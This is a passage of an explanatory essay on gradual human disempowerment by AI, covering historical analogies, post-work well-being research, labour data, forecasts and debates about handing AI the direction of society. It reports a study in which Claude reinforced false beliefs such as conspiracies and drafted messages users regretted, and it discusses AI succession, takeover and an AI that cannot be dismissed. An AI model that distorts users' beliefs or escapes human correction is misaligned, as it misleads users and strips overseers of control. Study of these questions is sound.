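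In the early nineteenth century, children were useful as workers, and many suffered for it. Britain banned children under nine from most textile mills in 1833 and later made school compulsory, so children became an expense to their parents but were much better off. Children cannot vote, and they depend mainly on love and on the laws adults make on their behalf. Governments also have a reason to protect them as future workers and taxpayers, but AI could remove that reason.

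People with disabilities won many of their rights by organising. In 1977 campaigners occupied a federal building in San Francisco for nearly four weeks until the government issued long-delayed rules against discrimination. Families and friends supported them, and anyone can become disabled. These rights can still shrink. In June 2026, according to a CBS News report cited in *The Quiet Erosion of Disability Rights* (Dow, 2026), the US Justice Department issued an opinion that states don't have to provide care in the community. The worst case is Nazi Germany, where propaganda presented disabled people as a cost to healthy workers and the state murdered at least 200,000 of them.

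Britain's constitutional monarch received £86 million of public money in 2024–25 and has almost no power over what the government does. Law, habit and popularity sustain the arrangement. Monarchs keep their privileges partly because they have stopped trying to rule. People in an AI-run society might similarly have comfort and respect but no say in important decisions.

### When the stronger party is not human

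In all these cases, the people with power were human. They could become old or disabled themselves, they could feel ashamed, and many had relatives among the people they supported. A superintelligence would have none of these reasons to be kind unless its makers gave it some equivalent. We therefore can't use past cases to estimate the odds of a good outcome, but they can show which protections failed and why. The Cherokee case, for example, shows that a court ruling is no use unless someone enforces it, which would still be true if the enforcers were machines.

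Biology has examples of unequal partnerships between other organisms, though without laws or affection. Most complex cells contain mitochondria, which supply energy and descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Mohseni cites a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do an essential job. Mohseni argues that very unequal partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction, as people do with livestock.

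Nobody in these examples designed the stronger party, but people might be able to build an AI that cares about them. This matters a lot in Mohseni's model, where an AI that cares enough about people leaves them well off even when it doesn't need them. Mohseni also points out that laws meant to protect people whatever the AI wanted would need somebody to enforce them. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on whether that one cares about them.

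Speed is another difference. By Allen's figures, British wages fell behind output for about sixty years before they began to catch up, and about as long passed between the collapse of the kelp industry and the law that protected crofters. If technology moved ten times as fast, people would have about six years to organise, vote and legislate, but they would not think any faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same arithmetic to the Cuban missile crisis, which would then have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

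### Criticisms and replies

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual disempowerment account leaves out most of what people do when they feel threatened. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down, so society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects political movements, counter-movements and large differences between countries, and thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the AI arrives. The historical cases support the prediction of resistance but don't show that resistance reliably works, since crofters won but handloom weavers lost after decades of protest.

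In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone could. He argues that people would still own capital after wages disappeared, and AI advisers could invest it for them. People with money would also decide which cultural products sold. Davidson asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of a few AI companies would lose power if truthful superintelligent advisers could warn them and the group was small enough to agree on a solution. He guesses that if AI does what people intend, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

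Kulveit replied that people can hold formal power without real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides how to spend the revenue. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, and the people nominally in charge to end up approving whatever the institution does. A reader objected that English kings did not lose power gradually and quietly, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II. The objection is a good one, though the later, peaceful part of the monarchy's decline fits Kulveit's description well.

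On culture, Kulveit answered that money doesn't protect people from ideas. Anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan have influenced what Elon Musk thinks about American politics, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson pointed out that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. Another reader suggested that the French court read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because no royalist was as witty. With AI, every cause could have a writer as witty as Voltaire, and people might choose the one on their side.

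They also disagreed about property. Davidson asked why owners of capital would depend on the state more than they do now. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Without wages, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes companies run by AI, answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. People probably would keep these powers formally, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether governments would still have to respect them.

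Davidson's last main point is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from AI. But in Mohseni's model, any agreement made later would reflect the AI's stronger bargaining position, which is a reason not to wait. Similarly, Scottish landlords would have had to offer kelp workers a better lease in 1810, when they still needed their labor, than in 1830.

Davidson's argument is more reassuring for humanity as a whole than for most individual people. If a few dozen people controlled the machines and kept their influence, humanity would still hold power, but everyone else would depend on what those few chose to do.

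## Whether people live well without necessary work

Even if the people who control the machines were generous, and everyone had a good home, excellent health care and an income nobody could take away, people would still have to decide what to do all day. Philosophers have asked what could make such a life good. Psychologists and economists have studied the closest real cases, such as unemployed people, pensioners and lottery winners.

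### Losing the job and losing the chores

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and use the wealth it creates sensibly. Human labour becomes obsolete, and society reaches *post-instrumentality*, his term for a condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. In most earlier utopias, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, people still face scarcity and illness but handle them better.

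Bostrom distinguishes losing paid work, which he calls *shallow redundancy*, from losing the need for any effort, which he calls *deep redundancy*. A teacher who loses her job to an AI still has to run to stay fit, take lessons to learn Italian and cook dinner for her children. Under deep redundancy, she wouldn't need to do these things either. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, describes two of its examples: tiny robots could condition a person's muscles during sleep, and an AI could edit a new language directly into the brain.

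Bostrom's answer to shallow redundancy is a leisure culture, which would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs. He thinks deep redundancy is harder because it removes the reason for many of those activities too. Someone who runs only for her health has no reason to run once a machine can keep her just as healthy. A runner still has a reason if she enjoys running or wants to cover the distance on her own legs, which no machine can do for her.

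Bostrom lists several things that could still be valuable, starting with pleasure, which technology could make far more intense and lasting. Experiences can also be good because of their objects, such as great beauty or a deep truth. People could do things for their own sake, and they could adopt *artificial purposes*, goals they take on to have something to strive for. They could also get purposes from their traditions and from one another. For example, a daughter who wants to honour her father at his funeral can't send a robot to do it, however well the robot speaks. Some people would add a share in self-government, which they would have only if people still directed society.

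In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Bostrom compares practical needs to an exoskeleton. Hunger, rent and children's bedtimes give life structure from the outside, and people have evolved to value much of what these needs make them do. If he is right, people without such needs would have to find another way to structure their days.

### A life of games

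John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, thinks games could provide much of that structure. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work is bad for most people and that they should be glad to lose it. He then compares two futures. In one, people merge with machines to stay useful. In the other, which he prefers, they give up trying to be useful and put their effort into games and other pursuits whose stakes they set themselves.

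Danaher borrows his account of games from Bernard Suits, who in *The Grasshopper* (1978) defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules that forbid her to carry it there, because those rules make the game possible. A superintelligence could put the ball in the hole every time, but she would still have to play her round herself.

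Danaher calls this future a virtual utopia, but his sense of "virtual" includes activities done without a headset, such as a chess tournament in a church hall. The tournament's goal is trivial, but the players' skill, courage, patience and friendships are real. This distinguishes his proposal from Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, an imaginary device that gives people the feeling of doing things while they float in a tank. Many people would refuse to enter the tank because they want to actually do those things, which they could in Danaher's utopia.

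### Marienthal, 1931 and 2020

The best-known study of people with nothing to do suggests that free time alone doesn't produce a leisure culture. A team from Vienna studied the Austrian village of Marienthal from November 1931 to May 1932, after its one textile factory closed during the Depression, according to *The Marienthal Study* from the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria. Beaumont (1934), in a review of *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal*, reports that the village had 1,486 people and that 367 of its 478 families lived entirely on unemployment relief.

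Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found that people did less as they had more time. Loans from the workers' library fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging. Most of the men no longer carried a watch, and many could hardly say how they had spent the day. The women were much busier because they still had to run their households. These findings fit Bostrom's comparison with an exoskeleton rather well.

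But the villagers were also very poor, and the poorest coped worst. The families that Jahoda and colleagues called "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, while the "apathetic" ones had about 19. The study had no comparison group of unemployed people with plenty of money, so it can't show how much of the apathy came from idleness and how much from hunger and worry.

In 2020 the Austrian employment service offered a job to everyone in the same municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, sorted 62 participants into similar pairs and chose one of each pair at random to start four months early. In February 2021 they compared the early starters with those still waiting. The early starters had more structure in their days, more social contact, and a stronger sense of recognition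 and shared purpose. On scales from 0 to 1, effects on the main outcomes, which included employment and economic security, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.65. Physical health hardly changed.

Most participants worked for a social enterprise on projects for the municipality, in jobs designed around their needs. These jobs were partly artificial purposes in Bostrom's sense, because the employment service created them for the sake of the people in them, although the work was also useful to the municipality. The early starters' average income was also 44 per cent higher, at €1,280 a month instead of €888, which complicates the comparison.

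In an experiment in a refugee camp in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to receive paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than money alone, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is good evidence that work has value beyond wages, but the refugees had few other ways to fill their time, and a rich society could offer many.

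### Unemployment hurts more than retirement

Larger studies also show that unemployment is bad for people. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined 237 studies that compared unemployed and employed people at one time and 87 that followed people over time. Unemployed people were about half a standard deviation more distressed, which means the average unemployed person was more distressed than roughly 70 per cent of employed people. About 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of those with jobs. The difference was larger in countries with weak protection for the unemployed, so money evidently matters.

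Other people's expectations matter too. In British survey data, the economist Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurt men less when more people around them were also unemployed. If nobody had a job, people might not feel ashamed of being out of work. But in Marienthal, about three quarters of families were out of work, and many still became apathetic.

Retirement is a better model for a world without jobs than unemployment, because retired people have an income and society approves of their leisure. Hugo Westerlund and colleagues (2010) followed 14,104 employees of France's national gas and electricity company through retirement. Their odds of reporting depressive symptoms were 40 per cent lower in the year after retiring than in the year before, and their odds of reporting mental fatigue were about 80 per cent lower. In Germany, Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that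 long-term unemployed people became substantially more satisfied with life when they officially retired. Their days presumably changed little, but they were no longer failing to meet society's expectation that they work.

Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010), however, compared countries with different pension ages and concluded that early retirement harms memory in people's early sixties. Retired people also differ from the citizens of Bostrom's utopia. Most can look back on decades of useful work, and many are still needed to look after grandchildren, run charities or care for a sick husband or wife. Nobody knows how 20-year-olds would fare if they had never been needed and never expected to be.

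### Lottery prizes and a thousand dollars a month

Lotteries come close to an experiment on wealth, because chance decides who wins. In 2016 the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 people who had played Swedish lotteries between 1994 and 2011. Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor, about $230,000. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than other players, even over a decade later, and most still had a significant part of the money. They were only slightly happier, and that difference could have been due to chance. The prizes made them more satisfied with their finances but not with their health, friends or families.

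The effect was also small relative to the prizes. The researchers estimated that each $100,000 raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations. Many winners worked fewer hours, but few stopped working. An earlier study by Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1 per cent of the prize, or about 16,000 kronor for a prize of 1.5 million.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a three-year trial of a smaller but regular payment in Texas and Illinois. The trial gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people aged 21 to 40, chosen at random, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. Participants' households had earned about $29,900 a year on average, so the larger payment raised household income by 40 per cent. Those who received it worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and the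 share of them in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and not noticeably more on exercise, child care or self-improvement.

The recipients' well-being rose in the first year but returned to the comparison group's level by the second. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that stress in the same trial also fell at first and then returned to the comparison group's level, and that mental health showed no improvement after the first year. Vivalt and colleagues think the recipients had got used to the money.

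Smaller trials have had better results. In Stockton, California, 131 people received $500 a month for two years, and *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* reports that they had less mental distress than 200 people who received nothing. In a trial among Black women in Georgia, *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026) found less distress and better sleep at 12 and 24 months. The Texas and Illinois trial deserves more weight because it was much larger and nearly everyone answered its surveys.

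Satisfaction lasted for the lottery winners but faded for people in the cash trial. One likely reason is that winners kept much of their money, while people in the trial spent nearly all of theirs and knew the payments would stop. A permanent dividend might therefore affect people more like a lottery prize. Neither study provides much evidence about life without work, though. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, people receiving the $1,000 payments still had an average of about $36,000 a year from other sources by the third year. They had gained only an hour or two of free time a week, and society still expected them to work.

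### Is there anything only people can do?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the comparison with AI that makes people look redundant. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks calling such a system "superhuman" devalues human agency because it reduces people to machines for completing tasks, which a better machine can outperform, and leaves out most of what matters in being human.

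Vallor's argument usefully corrects the idea that a life loses its value once a machine can produce more. A mother's time beside her sick son would still matter even if a sensor could monitor him better. Bostrom could agree, since several of the possible sources of value he lists don't require anyone to be the best at anything. But Vallor's case depends partly on her claim that AI systems feel nothing, which she made about the chatbots of 2024. Later systems might have feelings, or they might comfort the boy so well without them that he stops asking for his mother.

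The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* that AI's greatest effects will come from superintelligent tools that serve people too well, not from machines that threaten human survival. He worries that as the tools improve, people will depend less on one another. A man who needs help moving a sofa has to stay on reasonable terms with his neighbours. If a robot moves it, he and his neighbours have less reason to be polite to each other. An AI companion that is always patient and never needs comforting in return could have the same effect on friendship.

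People have become less dependent on one another before, with mixed results. According to the historian Stephanie Coontz, marrying for love is barely two centuries old. While survival depended on family, the choice of a husband or wife was too important to leave to the couple's feelings. People still married when they needed marriage less. Many marriages probably became kinder, and people in cruel ones found it easier to leave. But the share of American households with only one person rose from 13 per cent in 1960 to more than a quarter today. Some of those people are happy living independently, and others are lonely.

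Williams is probably right that people would have fewer ties if they needed each other less, but the remaining ties might be better. The change could be worse in one respect than the decline of marriage out of economic need, because people who left a bad marriage still needed friends and colleagues, and a good enough AI could replace them too.

### Purposes made up for their own sake

The last objection is that a purpose someone invents to avoid having none isn't a real purpose. Thaddeus Metz, who developed a leading theory of meaning in life, holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that people in deep utopia would lack an essential part of a meaningful life by Metz's standard. Thomas Hurka sees more value in games. In *Games and the Good* (2006), he argues that doing something difficult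 is good in itself, but better still if the goal is worth reaching, so curing a disease is a greater achievement than solving an equally hard puzzle.

Bostrom replies that people can be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, even if they don't produce any. They might do this better in deep utopia, where they would have more time and sharper minds. He also develops his own theory, in which meaning comes from a purpose that encompasses a person's life and reaches beyond it. Such a purpose, he argues, need not involve producing anything. Even if some meaning were lost, he thinks, intense pleasure and beauty might make up for it. Hammerton finds this promising but incomplete, because Bostrom doesn't provide a way to weigh meaning against pleasure.

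Suits had his own doubts. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, he imagines people in a utopia who take up carpentry and science as games because machines have already met every need. They eventually persuade themselves that the houses and discoveries are necessary, because they can't bear to think they are only playing.

Games that machines have mastered offer some evidence on whether people live well without necessary work. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and any phone can now do the same, yet the website Chess.com had more than 200 million registered members by 2025. One player who did stop was the Go champion Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He explained that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity he could not defeat. But Lee had spent his life trying to be the best in the world, while most players have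 always known that someone else was better.

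## What usage data and surveys show so far

Professional Go players were among the first people to watch a machine do their work better than they could. Many more people can now compare their work with a machine's, and researchers have begun to measure how much paid work AI can do, how heavily people rely on it, and where people think it is heading. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so this evidence covers only an early stage of handing work and decisions to AI.

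### Freelance work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, such as architectural plans, animations and data analysis. They bought most of the projects from freelancers. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the original brief and files, and trained evaluators compared its work with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's work met the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would have accepted it.

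Mazeika and colleagues score agents on 230 projects that they keep private. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them, or about 6 projects. By July 2026 the best score was 16.1 per cent, according to Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026). In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, or about 95 projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while two other leading models scored about 21 per cent.

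A rise like this could affect hiring quite suddenly. Clients don't know in advance which projects the AI will get right, so somebody has to check its work. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, an AI attempt costs $10 and checking it costs $40. A client who tries the AI first, and hires the freelancer if it fails, spends on average

50 + (1 − p) × 200 dollars,

where p is the automation rate. At 2.5 per cent, this comes to $245, so the client should go straight to the freelancer. At 16.1 per cent it is still $218. At 41.3 per cent it is $167, and trying the AI first saves money. With these made-up costs, the change comes when p passes 25 per cent.

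The index covers only part of what freelancers do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required physical work, conversations with the client or a long wait for results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. An architect, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and deal with neighbours' objections. The automation rate also counts a $50 project the same as a $10,000 one, so 41 per cent of the projects could account for a much smaller share of the money.

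### Jobs and everyday use

Few figures show how much work people have already lost to AI. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts. The firm found that companies had attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so this is roughly 1 per cent of the six-month total.

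The true number could be lower, because a company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. It could also be higher, because the count covers only companies that name AI as the reason, and a company that stops recruiting doesn't have to announce any cuts. Either way, the figure is weak evidence against a later collapse in wages, because in Korinek and Suh's example wages keep rising until machines can do about four-fifths of tasks.

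Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It also estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, or about $500 each. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who use AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025, and the share who never do fell from 51 to 38 per cent. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent.

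These all measure delegated work or its effects. People who delegate a task still decide what it is for, and can check the result and take the task back. Someone who loses her job to AI loses income and bargaining power, but her employer may still have full control of the system that replaced her. Even if AI scored 100 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a client would still have written the brief and could refuse the work. To measure lost control, researchers have to find out whether AI has led people away from what they believe or want.

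### When Claude's advice goes wrong

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to do this for individuals. Two of them had also worked with Kulveit on gradual disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software that kept the researchers from reading them.

They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't really think so, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless people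 need it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so a sailor who has satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars without being disempowered. Asking for advice doesn't count either.

A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude had assured users that spies or relatives were conspiring against them. Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer still. Signs of actual harm were also rare. Users had apparently adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, making remarks such as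 "it wasn't me".

Even a rate of one in 1,300 would come to about 76,000 conversations a day if a chatbot had 100 million. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment. The rate was lowest, at less than 1 per cent, for software, which was also the most common subject, at about 40 per cent of use.

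The rates are uncertain because another AI model classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter a lot when severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce two-thirds of the reported rate for distorted beliefs. The figures for actual harm, by contrast, leave out people who acted on bad advice and never came back to complain.

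Most worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Among rated conversations, these also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. If people enjoy advice that misleads them, competition between AI companies won't remove it, and companies that train their models on users' approval may encourage it. This supports Kulveit's view that people could lose influence without anyone intending it.

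But these users could close the chat and ask a friend. Sharma and colleagues did not study whether a hospital or government that depended on AI could go back to making its own decisions, and gradual disempowerment is mainly about that kind of control.

### What experts have forecast

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Taken together, the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about every *occupation* instead of every task, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify.

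Their answers about danger were inconsistent too. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, asked only about such an outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The answers show that many researchers took the danger seriously, but the numbers are not precise enough to use as odds.

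In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared experts with *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The tournament also asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this an average chance of 2.3 per cent, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more so, but this doesn't show that either group underestimated the risk of extinction.

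In a later project, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI and had them discuss it at length, but neither side changed its estimates much. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe that ended or crippled humanity by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Their estimates were far closer for the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 32 per cent for the sceptics. Their disagreement was therefore more about when AI might displace people than about whether it could.

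### What the public thinks

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In late September, 64 per cent of 2,140 adults said so, and only 8 per cent said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents could call every aim important without having to give anything up. But *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) found that 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

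Question wording matters at least as much in surveys of the public as in surveys of experts. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a May and June survey of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely and only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 73 and 27 per cent figures are compatible because people can be concerned about an outcome they don't think is likely.

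Quinnipiac University also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Fifty-two per cent chose humans using AI, and 33 per cent chose AI agents. Most Americans' main fear is therefore closer to Drexler's, that powerful people with powerful tools will no longer need citizens, than to the fear that machines will stop being tools.

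Public opinion of AI has not closely followed its abilities. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and it was still 52 per cent in June 2026, after three years of rapid progress. But according to Semafor, nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier.

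Americans also don't represent the world. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 35 per cent of Americans considered AI's effect on society negative, 10 per cent considered it positive, and most considered it mixed. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. In several of the poorer countries, though, Ipsos's online samples overrepresent educated city dwellers.

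People who dislike where AI is going often use it anyway. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, uses AI to help create assignments but is deeply concerned about what it does to children. We therefore can't tell from rising use whether people consent to a society run by AI, since a teacher or a firm may adopt it just to keep up with others.

Few polls ask about that directly. TechSpot reports that in a Quinnipiac survey of 1,397 Americans in March 2026, 15 per cent said they would be willing to work for an AI boss. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked people whether they would like their country to replace some members of parliament with an algorithm. In Europe 51 per cent were in favour, as were 75 per cent in China, while 60 per cent of Americans were against. The survey came before ChatGPT, and respondents had to imagine the algorithm, so many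 may only have been expressing a low opinion of politicians.

### Protector or successor?

Polls seldom show why people hold their views. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasons given by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast from 2018 to March 2026. A group of AI models broke the guests' arguments into five kinds of premise: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises where each disagreement began.

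In disagreements about existential risk, 40 per cent of these starting points were about causes, 26 per cent were forecasts and only 11 per cent were about values. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks people could recover from failures. Yampolskiy thinks a self-modifying system can never be made permanently safe, and that there would be no second chance. On jobs, nearly half of the disagreements began with forecasts, mostly about whether new work will replace the old as it has in the past.

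Disagreements about AI companions seemed to depend more on values and on what counts as a real relationship, although the sample was too small to be sure. Only 26 per cent of the opposing pairs on this subject actually contradicted each other, compared with 82 per cent on existential risk.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and what they say in public may not be what convinced them. The AI models' reports of the arguments seem accurate, since two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. If the results are right, evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute about existential risk, though Rosenberg and Karger's project with 22 people suggests this may happen slowly.

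One question Koçak and colleagues drew from the debate was whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. They found 20 optimistic arguments and 16 pessimistic ones. Several optimists said superintelligence could save people from nuclear war or engineered diseases. The most common pessimistic argument was that people would become obsolete and AI would take over as the dominant species.

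But four of the optimistic arguments were about machines carrying life, or humanity's legacy, to other planets even if biological humans died. Two of the pessimistic arguments started from almost the same forecast, that machines will outlast us because they can hibernate and repair themselves. These guests mostly agreed about what would happen but disagreed about whether it would be good. Values may therefore matter more to the question of succession than to existential risk in general, and data on freelance work or job losses could not settle a disagreement about values.

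## Should people hand over the direction of society?

Whether AI becomes humanity's protector or its successor may depend partly on what people agree to give it. *Handover* means deliberately giving AI the direction of society, not only particular tasks. People in Silicon Valley began to argue openly about the idea in the autumn of 2026, and critics there call it "handoverism". Some people who accept it think a good enough AI would rule better than humans do. Others accept it reluctantly because they can't see how people would stay in charge of something so much cleverer.

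### Tasks, decisions and the final say

A city council could give an AI system varying degrees of power over its buses. If the AI drafts a timetable and the council votes on it, the council has delegated a task. If the AI sets the routes and fares itself, but the council can overrule or replace it, the council has delegated decisions that it can take back. If the AI also decides whether anyone may overrule it, the council has given up the final say. A society that did this with all its important decisions would have completed a handover.

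Governments often delegate decisions and keep the final say. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set British interest rates without asking ministers, but the government chooses the inflation target, and Parliament could end the arrangement with an ordinary law. Britain would still govern itself if an AI took the Bank's place, even if the AI set rates far better than any economist.

A country that could take back any one ministry from AI may be unable to take back all of them at once. A health ministry that regretted using AI could borrow human officials from other ministries. But if every ministry had relied on AI for thirty years, there would be no experienced officials to borrow. The country would have lost the final say over its government without ever voting to give it up, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to happen.

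### Alexander's five versions

The best-known defence of handover is *Against Against Handover*, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. Alexander treats government as a service. If it is only a service, people should care about how well it keeps them safe and settles their disputes, and much less about who or what provides it. Surgery is a similar service, in that few patients want to take part in their own.

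In *AI*, the first of three newsletter posts on handoverism, Parekh (2026) describes five versions of the idea: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Most of the names come from human politics. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic, and for decades it left daily government to elected politicians but removed them when it thought they had gone too far. A Kemalist AI would presumably behave similarly. A president runs the government, while a parliament divides power among members who can disagree. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves the rest to them.

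A ruler that interferes little may still be hard to remove. To stop all violence, a night watchman would have to be stronger than every army, so nobody could dismiss it against its will. People might rarely notice it, but it would still have the final say over the use of force.

The last version has no such limits, and Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks it is the one Alexander favours. He imagines that people have built a godlike AI and are satisfied that it is fully aligned, and asks why they shouldn't tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". If an AI already wants the best outcome and can find it, instructions from people either change nothing or make the outcome worse. This argument is hard to dispute if both conditions hold. But it is not obvious that anyone could establish that they do, or that the best outcome for people is the same regardless of who chooses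 it.

Teslo calls *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent people in AI safety, the most concrete account of handover.

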